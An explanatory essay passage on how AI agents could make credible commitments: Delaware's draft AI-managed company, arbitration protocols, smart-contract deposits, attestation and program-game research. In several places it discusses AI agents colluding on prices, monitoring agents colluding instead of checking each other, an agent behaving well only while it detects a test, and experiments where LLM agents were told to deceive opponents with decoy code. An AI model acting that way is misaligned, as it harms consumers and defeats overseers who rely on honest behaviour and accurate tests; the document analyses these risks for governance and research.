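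That draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It could do any lawful business except banking. It would have exactly one owner, called its member.

No AIC exists yet. On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, and Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027. The bill would then need votes from three fifths of the members of each house.

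During the trial, only an existing Delaware entity could form an AIC, so a person who wanted one would have to set up an ordinary company first. One AIC could not own another. An AIC could also deal only with other entities, which seems to rule out selling to consumers. Luna, Quinn's main example of an AI manager, runs a small shop in San Francisco, but could not do so as an AIC in the trial because its customers are people.

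Applicants would go before a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, though the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full.

### What the other side of a deal would get

An ordinary Delaware company can start with almost no money. An AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the Secretary of State, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that minimum. The owner would have to pay in more whenever the AIC fell short.

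Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has assets of $450,000 and debts of $300,000. Its agent then makes a mistake, and the AIC owes business customers $80,000 as a result. Its debts are now $380,000, so it needs assets above $480,000, and the owner must add a little over $30,000. If the owner doesn't, a creditor can enforce the duty.

This gives a claimant much better security than a company set up for a single agent with no capital. It is weaker than a deposit in a smart contract, because the capital isn't reserved for any one deal. If twenty customers each have a $50,000 claim against an AIC with $100,000 left, they recover a tenth of what it owes them unless the owner can make up the rest.

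An AIC would also be easy to trace. It would need a registered agent, a firm with a staffed Delaware office that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to name its owner and disclose its registration number, the owner's liability shield and the date the trial ends. It would also have to say that the state does not endorse it and explain how to complain. A customer who went ahead would accept the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, as the only place to bring a dispute.

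The agent would have to document everything it did in a signed record, and the owner would have to keep the business records for at least two years after leaving the trial. State officials could inspect them on request, but the draft gives customers no such right. The state's copies would be exempt from its freedom-of-information law, which Quinn identifies as the big transparency question. (Whether logs like these would reveal a harmful agreement is a matter for auditors.)

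Officials could suspend an AIC immediately if they had reasonable grounds to think its owner was breaking the rules or acting against public policy, and could order its dissolution. Applicants would have to swear they could shut their agent down. Each test could last 24 months, the sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the Act would lapse 36 months after becoming law.

Under this arrangement, an agent's promise could outlast the agent, because its owner would have to carry out any continuing duties after the trial ended or find somebody else to do so. The arrangement could therefore suit an agent that binds itself, even though both its owner and the state can stop it.

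### How strong is the shield?

In return for the capital, the owner would get a liability shield. The AIC alone would owe its debts, and as long as it had adequate capital, nobody could make the owner pay by arguing that the AIC was merely the owner's tool or agent. The shield would not cover an owner who used the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or who should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose.

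TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, finds this too generous and poorly justified. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, Ann Lipton, another law professor, has the opposite worry, that an AIC might not protect its owner as intended.

The draft gives some grounds for both views, because the duty to top up the capital has no stated limit. Suppose the mistake in the example had cost customers $2.5 million instead of $80,000. The AIC's debts would then be $2.8 million and it would need assets above $2.9 million, so the owner would have to add about $2.45 million, nearly all of the debt, despite not being liable for it. Another clause protects the owner from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to decide which clause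 prevails.

If courts fully enforced the owner's duty to top up, the shield would add little. If they didn't, victims might recover only the minimum capital, for which the draft gives no figure. People who never chose to deal with the AIC would fare worst, since the warnings go only to its customers. Even under full enforcement, the owner could pay no more than its assets, and it would itself be a company or a similar entity. The committee would check those assets when the owner applied.

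### Would an AIC's contract bind it?

These duties don't settle whether a particular contract binds the company, but other parts of the draft help. It makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", a label that DeMott thinks the law should not give to software, and presumes that the manager intended whatever it did. These rules are probably enough to settle the question for a routine purchase.

The draft also addresses the question of knowledge that the Singapore court left open in *Quoine v B2C2*. It presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its agent holds or could work out from its abilities and training. If A's agent finds and exploits a bug in B's agent, A can no longer argue that it didn't know because no human looked. But the presumption is broad, because a model trained on much of the internet could work out many facts it never considered during the deal. The draft doesn't explain how a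 company could show that its agent had missed something.

A contract outside the company's stated purpose is harder to enforce. An AIC has only the powers it needs for that purpose, and outsiders are deemed to know everything in its public filings, including the purpose. Suppose the agent of an AIC that exists to sell lamps promises to help pay for a security measure on a shared network. The company could later refuse to pay, arguing that the promise was beyond its powers and that the other side knew this. A deployer whose agent is merely a tool cannot make that argument, so in this respect the new entity could make an agent's promises less credible than existing law does.

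*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, describes a stricter rule, under which a contract would bind the company only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had authority. The draft contains no such rule and leaves the gaps to ordinary contract law.

### Who wants it, and who would run it

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that banning companies run by agents would fail, because the technology already exists and people will use it. They would rather give these agents a legal form, so that victims have "a defined target" for claims and officials can monitor what the agents do. If the United States offers no accountable legal form, they expect the activity to move offshore, to anonymous systems that no court can reach.

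Victims can already sue the deployer under existing law, and the AIC would put a shielded company in the deployer's place, which weakens the argument that it gives them someone to sue. They would gain only the capital and the public record. The offshore argument is also weak in the worst cases, since somebody who wants to stay anonymous won't apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The scheme makes most sense for honest deployers who want strangers to trust them.

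John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest in the public case for the AIC, which comes from the official who would run the scheme and the founder whose firm helped design it.

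The draft doesn't require anyone to buy Norm Ai's software, but it does concentrate power. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members, set the minimum capital and either administer the sandbox or choose who does. Applicants could not appeal against the committee's decisions, and outsiders could not see the applications. The state also has a financial interest, because fees and taxes from companies bring in about a third of its revenue. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit".

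On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that Comer's investigation could lead to a federal law restricting such state schemes.

### A record of what the agents agreed

The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a technology firm, have started from contracts instead of companies. Arbitration is a private substitute for a lawsuit, in which both sides agree to accept the decision of someone they have appointed. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that agents can already make payments and prove that they have permission to, but lack a reliable record of who agreed to what, and under which law. People leave such a record without trying, in their messages, drafts and signed copies.

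According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, a consortium that includes both organisations launched the protocol on 24 June 2026. A deal under it might go like this:

1. The seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. As the Legal Context Protocol's specification sets out, the file shows where to find the terms of sale, whether the buyer has to accept them expressly, and how and where to settle disputes. The example in the specification names the association's commercial arbitration rules and New York.
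2. The file also contains a hash of the terms. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document, and changing even one comma produces a different one.
3. The buyer's agent reads the file before paying, downloads the terms and calculates their hash. If the two hashes match, the agent has the right version.
4. The agent signs its acceptance. In the software that Integra supplies, a blockchain stores proof that the document existed and a record of the agreement.
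5. If the deal goes wrong, either side can take the record to an arbitrator. A court can then enforce the award, and the Legal Context Protocol's documentation counts more than 170 countries whose courts do so under an international treaty, the New York Convention.

The protocol solves a narrow problem well. When two agents exchange a thousand messages in a minute, their deployers may disagree about which version of the terms applied, and a matching hash should settle that dispute. The hash doesn't prove that the goods arrived or that the buyer's agent understood the terms it accepted.

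Much of the rest is ordinary arbitration. A business can already put an arbitration clause in its online terms, and American law already lets programs form contracts. The American Arbitration Association also has a panel of specialists for smart-contract disputes, which it describes in *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes*.

Arbitration is also too expensive for small deals. If bringing a claim costs $1,000, nobody will bring one over a $50 lamp, and a seller who knows this can keep cheating buyers. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the documentation, therefore suggests other methods. Trusted software could check what the seller delivered against what it promised before the payment goes through, or a program could hold the buyer's money until some condition is met. Both are forms of deposit, so someone must again decide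 whether the condition has been met.

An AIC could publish its terms through the protocol but might not be able to use an arbitrator, because the Delaware draft gives the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over disputes arising from the trial.

There is no clear sign yet that anyone has settled a dispute through the protocol. A business gains little from publishing the file until agents look for it, and developers have little reason to make agents look until businesses publish it. The association's reputation may help, but Four Pillars asks whether the standard will survive. The protocol also has possible rivals, including the Agentic Dispute Protocol, an Internet-Draft on the IETF's site (2025) that covers how the parties and the arbitrator exchange documents once a dispute has begun.

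### I will if enough others will

Delaware's scheme and the protocol are mainly useful for deals between two parties, but some valuable commitments need many more. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose shared systems outside the agents, including ways to tie an agent to the person responsible for it and ways for agents to bind themselves. One of these is the assurance contract, in which each party promises to pay only if enough others promise too.

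Suppose ten firms share a network. Each can pay 4 for a security measure that is worth 1 to every firm, including itself. If all ten pay, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. But whatever the others do, a firm gains only 1 from the 4 it spends, so it is better off by 3 if it doesn't pay. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players, and without a contract nobody pays.

Now suppose each firm's agent locks 4 in a smart contract. If all ten have signed by Friday, the contract pays for the ten measures. Otherwise it returns the money, so no agent can end up paying alone. If the other nine have signed, an agent gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of them has refused, the agent gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, whether or not the agent trusts the others.

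The weakness is that one stubborn firm, or one broken agent, can stop the whole deal. A lower threshold avoids this but lets some firms benefit without paying:

| Signatures needed | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each firm that stays out | Refusals the deal survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 0 |

The payoffs assume that exactly the required number of firms sign. With a threshold of seven, a signer that pulled out would drop from 3 to 0, so the seven stay in. An eighth firm that joined would drop from 7 to 4, so it stays out. Every firm would rather be one of the three outsiders, and the deal fails if four firms hold out.

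A deal can also fail because everyone expects it to, since a firm loses nothing by refusing to sign if nobody else will. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that a sponsor pay a bonus to those who signed if the deal falls through. With a threshold of ten and a bonus of 0.5, a firm gets 0.5 instead of 0 by signing a deal that fails, and 6 instead of 0 by providing the last signature a deal needs. Signing is therefore strictly better whatever the others do. The sponsor pays nothing if all ten firms sign, but if one refuses, it pays the other nine a total of 4.5.

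People already use assurance contracts without any new law. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, charges backers only if a project reaches its funding target. Agents could make such contracts practical for smaller and more frequent deals, because they can read terms, lock money and track deadlines at little cost.

They would also make identity matter more. In the example, the contract holds money, so a false signer has to pay like anyone else. But many commitments are promises to act or not to act, and for those the contract can only count signatures. With a threshold of seven, one firm could create six agents, sign six times and do nothing. An honest firm that signed seventh would install its measure alone and get 1 − 4 = −3.

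Chan and colleagues' proposals for agent identity address this problem. If each agent carries a credential that links it to a legally responsible person or company, the contract can count deployers instead of agents. An AIC's registration number would be a simple credential of this kind, although a deployer that owned several AICs could sign several times unless the contract also checked who owned them. Other credentials could certify what an agent can do or how it behaved in tests. Somebody has to issue these credentials and withdraw any that turn out to be false, so a purely technical scheme tends to end up needing an institution.

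Ten sellers could use the same contract to each promise to raise their prices only if the other nine do, so none would have to go first and lose customers. Institutions run by people have an advantage over code here, because people can consider what a commitment is for. An AIC that signed would be acting unlawfully, and the Court of Chancery could dissolve it. Courts can also refuse to enforce an arbitrator's award that upholds a price-fixing deal. But the sellers could instead use a smart contract on a public blockchain, which requires neither Delaware's permission nor an arbitrator's help.

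## Does disclosed code really bind? Smart contracts, attestation and model weights

All four views of how to govern these agents assume that a commitment made in code will hold. If it doesn't, both the useful deals and the cartels will fail. In practice, a deposit in a smart contract can bind its owner quite firmly to a few narrow things, whereas showing someone a neural network binds its owner to much less.

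### A deposit, step by step

Suppose firms A and B agree that each will install a security measure on their shared network by noon on Friday. The payoffs are the usual ones: 2 each if both install it, 0 each if neither does, and 3 for a firm that skips it while the other is left with −1. A smart contract could hold them to the deal like this:

1. One of the agents publishes the contract on a blockchain, where it gets an address and anyone can read its code. Both agents check the terms.
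2. Each agent sends a deposit of 1.5 to that address. If only one deposit arrives by Monday, the contract refunds it, so neither firm can end up bound alone.
3. The contract holds the money until a stated condition can be tested. Here the condition is that a security scan on Friday finds the measure in place.
4. The contract can't run the scan. Every computer that keeps the blockchain has to repeat each calculation and get the same answer, so a contract can only use data that somebody has already put on the ledger. An outside service, usually called an oracle, runs the scan and posts a signed result.
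5. The contract doesn't start by itself either. Somebody sends it a request to settle and pays a small fee. It checks the oracle's signature, returns the deposit of any firm that passed and keeps the deposit of any firm that failed.

In this game, a firm gains 1 by skipping the measure, whatever the other firm does, so any deposit above 1 makes installing it the better choice.

A deposit of 1.5 is only 0.5 above the minimum needed to deter the agents from skipping the measure. If they deposit a cryptocurrency whose price falls by 40% before Friday, the deposit will be worth 0.9 and skipping the measure will be profitable again.

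The contract must also specify what happens to a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the other firm seems fair and leaves the incentive to install unchanged. But A would then earn 1.5 whenever the oracle wrongly reported that B had failed, which gives A a reason to tamper with the report.

### When the data feed is wrong

Suppose the scan catches a firm that skipped the measure with probability c, and wrongly fails a firm that installed it with probability f. If the deposit is d, a firm that skips expects to lose cd of it, and an honest firm expects to lose fd. Installing is better only if

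(c − f)d > 1.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of failing an honest firm | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | no deposit is enough |

A bigger deposit makes up for a poor scan, but it costs honest firms money. In the third row, where the deposit is just over 2.5, an honest firm loses about 0.25 per deal on average.

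The oracle may also lie. A firm that skips the measure and gets a clean report earns 3 instead of 2, so it would pay the oracle up to 1 for that report. This is a small bribe, but an oracle that serves 10,000 such contracts could collect 10,000 bribes at once and then close. A contract can follow the majority of five oracles, so that a cheat has to corrupt three, but this doesn't help if all five copy their data from the same website.

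Smart contracts therefore work best for events that take place on the blockchain itself, such as whether a payment arrived before a deadline.

### Owners, side deals and substitutes

Many smart contracts let an owner change the rules after launch, mostly to fix bugs. In a common design, one part sits at the published address, holds the money and passes every request to a second part, which contains the rules. The owner can redirect those requests to a new set of rules at any time, so an agent that checked the contract on Monday may face different terms on Friday.

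A careful agent can check the code for this power and refuse the deal if it finds it. It could also accept a contract that requires the owner to announce changes a week in advance. If the deal lasts only four days, no change announced after it starts can affect it, and the owner can still fix bugs for later users.

Side contracts are harder to guard against because A may never find out about them. Suppose a rival of A offers B a payment of 1 to leave the measure out. B would then get 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 by cheating and 2 by keeping its word. The rival can put the offer in a smart contract, so B doesn't have to trust the rival to pay. Any payment above 0.5 would make cheating worthwhile for B, so anyone who would gain more than that from breaking up the deal can afford to offer one.

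Buyers could use the same method against a cartel. If two sellers have each deposited 1.5 to keep their prices high, a large customer could pay one of them a little over 0.5 to undercut the other.

A party can also keep to the letter of a commitment while evading its purpose. For example, a seller that would lose a deposit if it cut its price could set up a second company and sell the same goods there for less. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that a simple automatic device is easy to trust because it works separately from the agent's complicated reasoning, but that the agent can still arrange its surroundings so that it can cheat. The article also expresses doubt that such devices could represent most of the contracts agents would want to make.

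It distinguishes threats from deals by whether the other side will help with verification. The more elaborate ways of proving one's intentions need that help, and a victim of extortion has little reason to give it. Simple devices work without it, so they suit threats better than they suit complicated trade agreements. This is mildly reassuring about extortion by sophisticated agents, but not about cartels, because their members are willing to inspect each other.

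### The DAO

The best-known failure of a smart contract involved a flaw in code that anyone could read. The DAO, launched in 2016, was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain with no managers. Investors sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to spend it. That June, somebody used the flaw to drain about $50 million.

The flaw was that when an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment. Since the contract had not yet reduced the balance, it paid again, so an account with a balance of 100 could collect 100 many times. Swapping the two steps would have prevented this.

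The attacker did only what the code allowed, so if the code was the whole agreement, nobody had stolen anything. Most people involved with Ethereum disagreed. The fund's rules kept the attacker from moving the money for several weeks. In July, the operators of most of Ethereum's computers adopted new software that transferred the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic.

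The reversal showed that the people who run a blockchain can undo a transaction if enough of them agree. They did so for a fund that held a noticeable share of all ether, but they are unlikely to do so for a forfeited deposit. The promise that nobody can stop the contract is therefore close to true for an ordinary deal, even when the code has a bug.

Programmers can reduce this risk by proving mathematically that a contract meets a written specification. Attempting such a proof would probably have exposed The DAO's mistake, if somebody had thought to specify that nobody may withdraw more than their balance.

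### Proving which program is running

Anyone can read a smart contract's code on the ledger, but most AI agents run on servers that the other party can't inspect, so the deployer could disclose one program and run another.

The simplest precaution is a hash, the kind of fingerprint that the Legal Context Protocol uses for terms of sale. A deployer can publish the hash of a model's weights while keeping the weights secret. If it later gives the weights to an arbitrator, the arbitrator can use the hash to check that they are the ones it committed to. But the hash doesn't show that the negotiating agent is running on those weights. It is also as sensitive to small changes as the programs that compare texts, because changing one number among billions produces a new hash even if the model behaves as before.

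Attestation connects the hash to a running machine. It relies on a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer:

1. B's agent sends A's server a fresh random number.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights as they load into a protected area of memory, which even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
3. The protected software creates a new signing key. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and the public half of the new key.
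4. B's agent checks that a genuine chip signed the statement, and that the hash belongs to a version of the software it has already examined.
5. From then on, B's agent accepts only messages signed with the new key.

The random number prevents A from reusing an old attestation, and the new key prevents it from attesting one machine while communicating through another.

Protected software usually runs only somewhat more slowly. The main weakness is that the deployer, who is the party under suspicion, may have the server in its own building. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory, sometimes by measuring how long operations take and sometimes by attaching equipment to the hardware. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign false attestations until the manufacturer finds out and revokes the key. Renting the server from a cloud company helps if that company is honest,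 but everyone still has to trust the manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusted hardware. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that the model with a certain hash produces a certain output from a certain input. The prover's software converts the model's arithmetic into an enormous set of equations and generates a short proof that they hold. Another program can check this proof quickly without access to the weights.

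However, generating the proof for a large model can easily take thousands of times as much computing as running the model. If a decision costs one cent and the proof costs 10,000 times as much, the proof costs $100, which might be acceptable for a merger but not for the sale of a lamp.

The two sides can save money by requiring proofs for only 1% of decisions, chosen at random after the decisions are made. The average cost then falls to $1 per decision, but a cheat has only a 1% chance of getting caught, so the deposit has to be more than 100 times the gain from cheating. They could also require a proof only when somebody disputes a decision, and make the loser pay for it.

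A deployer can cheat even with a perfect proof. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a deployer could run the model twenty times, pick the answer it likes best, and prove that the model produced it. To prevent this, both sides can contribute to the random numbers, as in the joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues describe. The deployer might also ignore the model's answer, unless the answer directly triggers a payment or other action.

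Smart contracts, attestation and many zero-knowledge proofs depend on cryptography, some of which is now in doubt. On 2 December 2026, ONCD, NSA and CISA, three US government bodies that deal with cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and plan to move their own systems to newer methods by the middle of 2027. Neither statement names the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports that they include elliptic-curve cryptography, which Ethereum and many attestation systems use for signatures. Somebody who could forge those signatures could spend another agent's money or attest to software that isn't running. NIST (2026), the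 US standards agency, remains confident in the newer standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, a separate attack on the mathematics behind those standards falls far short of breaking them. The group expects the attack to improve and recommends building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one method with another, which is hard to do in a smart contract that nobody can alter. The risk is small for a deposit locked until Friday and larger for a commitment meant to last twenty years.

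### Why the weights don't settle what an agent will do

Suppose A's agent has proved which weights it is running. B still doesn't know how the agent will behave, because that depends on more than the weights. The deployer's instructions, or prompt, might tell the same model to match a rival's price or to undercut it. The agent's tools and its notes from earlier deals also matter. For example, a model that can look up B's stock levels may bargain harder than one that can't. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version halfway through the deal.

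An attestation could cover the weights, the prompt, the tools, the settings and the starting memory, and the deployer could freeze them all until the deal is over. The agent would still respond to whatever it reads before then, including messages from B. B might even use the disclosed details to find a message that gets A's agent to drop its commitment or accept a worse bargain, so full disclosure carries risks for A as well.

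Reading the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because they contain no readable rule for when the agent will cooperate. Researchers can identify what some parts of a network represent, but not yet well enough to predict what a large model will do in an unfamiliar deal. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that even a much more intelligent reader might struggle, just as people still can't fully explain the behaviour of a nematode with 302 neurons. The paper also discusses building agents from parts small enough to understand separately, but says this would probably not be enough, because an agent could misuse a part that looks trustworthy.

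One commenter objected that the worm is a poor comparison. Researchers know how its neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are, whereas anyone with a model's weights can run it. Another commenter suggested that two agents could test copies of each other in made-up situations where betrayal would pay.

Testing A's agent is more promising than trying to interpret its weights, and it resembles the approach of the programs that simulate their opponents. But B learns only how the agent behaves in the situations B thought to test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player tested on certain inputs can change its behaviour on all the others without anyone noticing.

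For now, it is often more practical to restrict what the model can do than to read its weights. The deployer can route the model's payments through a short, ordinary program that refuses any above 5, say, or releases money only when the other firm passes its scan. B's agent can read fifty lines of code, and A's server can attest that the model can't bypass them. This works only if a programmer can state the commitment exactly, which is possible for "install this measure by Friday" but not for "negotiate in good faith".

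### When the other side cannot see the switch

The theory of program games originally assumed that each program sees all of the other. Duclaux and colleagues extend it to programs that see only part of each other. Their computer-checked version, written in the language Lean, has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI models wrote most of it, using definitions and theorem statements that the researchers designed. Because Lean checks the proofs, a reader deciding whether to trust the results can concentrate on ten basic definitions.

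FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settle what happens when it meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, making the same swap in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 3, while the other program cooperates and gets −1.

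They also correct an error in the earlier work. One of its programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". This program defects against everybody once it can search far enough, although Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Finding the proof would make the program defect, and the statement would then be true because the program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Mistakes like this are easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to have a computer check the proofs.

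Duclaux and colleagues' result about hidden changes matters more for governance. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that makes whatever move they like and looks the same to the other player. The paper proves that if both players can do this, the equilibria in which players don't randomise lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

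Suppose that both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A swaps its program for a lookalike that defects, B's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates and A gets 3. A therefore has the same incentive to defect as it would without the programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can secretly switch its code. If A can do so, A will defect in any equilibrium of this kind. B then gets −1 by cooperating and at least 0 by always defecting, so B defects too. B therefore gains nothing by being transparent when A is opaque.

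The theorem describes many real arrangements. A deployer that publishes only a hash can run something else, and a deployer whose attestation leaves out the prompt can change the prompt. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

A deposit avoids this problem because it changes the payoffs of the ordinary game. With a deposit of 1.5, mutual cooperation is that game's only equilibrium, even if neither side knows anything about the other's program. The smart contract depends on evidence of what each player did, which is often much easier to get than evidence of what a neural network will do. Two completely opaque agents can therefore bind themselves to install a security measure, or to keep a published price high, as long as an honest oracle can check whether they did.

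### How much transparency is enough?

Most agents will know only part of the truth about each other. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a probability for each opponent it might be facing. They measure transparency as the share of the original uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, so 0 means a program learns nothing and 1 means it knows exactly whom it is facing. The other important number is caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it puts at least 80% probability on opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure who they were.

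They used eight programs and the payoffs from the running example. One program always cooperates and another always defects. FairBot and its mirror image search for proofs. The other four look at how the opponent treats simpler programs. For example, one cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

When the programs can see each other completely, the possible equilibria include full cooperation, full defection, and one in which both sides cooperate 11/18 of the time. To find out which is most likely, the researchers started with random mixtures of the eight programs and let those that earned more than average become more common. All 1,000 populations ended up cooperating fully, and FairBot survived in every one.

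Barasz and colleagues had worried about opponents that cooperate with every program except yours. Adding one such opponent aimed at FairBot and another aimed at FairBot's mirror image lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation, but only to 97.5%.

With partial transparency, cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. In one version of the experiment, it is hard for a program to distinguish between opponents that behave alike. In the other, it is hard to distinguish between opponents whose code looks alike.

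| Caution | Threshold when similar behaviour causes confusion | Threshold when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first version, with a caution of 0.8, both sides defect in every equilibrium when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Even then, the programs are on average about as uncertain as if they had narrowed the eight possible opponents down to three equally likely ones. Completely cautious programs cooperate fully only if they can identify their opponent with certainty.

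Some of this abruptness comes from the design, because every program in a given run uses the same cutoff and either cooperates or doesn't. The single threshold also depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite answer, cooperation at high caution also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears between them. They acknowledge a large gap between these small programs and large language models.

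They worry that AI agents meant to check each other will collude instead, and they suggest limiting how much such agents can find out about one another. The same idea might be tried on pricing agents. But if the model is roughly right, a regulator could reduce transparency from 0.9 to 0.5 and achieve nothing, then reduce it to 0.47 and end all cooperation, including useful deals as well as cartels. The regulator would also need to know how cautious the agents were. The simulations set this in advance, but nobody can simply look it up for a real agent.

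## What do real AI agents do when they can read each other?

The simulations in the last section used eight small programs that researchers chose in advance. Most AI agents today use a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes prose and code. Researchers have begun putting these models into the same kinds of games.

In some experiments, agents see each other's code or written strategy before they act. These are easy to confuse with experiments in which the agents are sellers who see only each other's prices. The price experiments have attracted more attention, but they can't show what happens when agents read each other's code or strategies.

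### Two early tournaments

In 2013, the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to analyse this code went so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. For a second tournament in 2014, the organisers gave programs a safe built-in way to run their opponents instead.

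### How well can a model read a strategy?

Language models are much better at reading programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Random guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was following the logic and not just recognising a program called Tit For Tat. Some weaker models did badly until the researchers asked them to reason step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40% to 80%.

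This test is easier than a real program game because the opponent's behaviour is fixed and the model doesn't have to work out how two programs will respond to each other. The models also made more mistakes with programs that use random numbers, as Oesterheld's copying program does.

Even a fairly low error rate matters when two agents have to read each other correctly. Suppose each agent will cooperate if it recognises the other as cooperative, and each has an independent 88% chance of recognising this. Both will cooperate only about 77% of the time. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, which would raise this figure.

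### Programs that models write for each other

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents, both using the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read the opposing program as it ran. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

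The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group to deceive their opponents whenever it would help. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each program after reading the code and the agent's private description of its strategy. According to these classifications, the deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones that regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. However, they did not score much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

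A model can evidently plan to deceive without managing to do it. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to look one move ahead and hide this behind a decoy function that resembled a much simpler rule. It also planned to add a misleading comment, but the researchers' instructions banned comments. The program it wrote contains no decoy, and the look-ahead is in plain view.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but they did most of their reading between games and built their responses into their next programs. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of what the opponent had just done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat.

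Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the types that scored best became more common. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type could each become established, so reading each other's code did not guarantee that honest agents would win.

The highest cooperation rate, 85.5% of moves, comes from a separate test with another model, DeepSeek-V3. Pairs of agents wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with programs similar to themselves, without agreeing on any text beforehand. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. Code reading may not explain these results, because the prompt also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce plenty of cooperation without it. It is therefore unclear whether checking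 for similarity solves the problem with programs that compare texts, which defect against each other if a single character differs.

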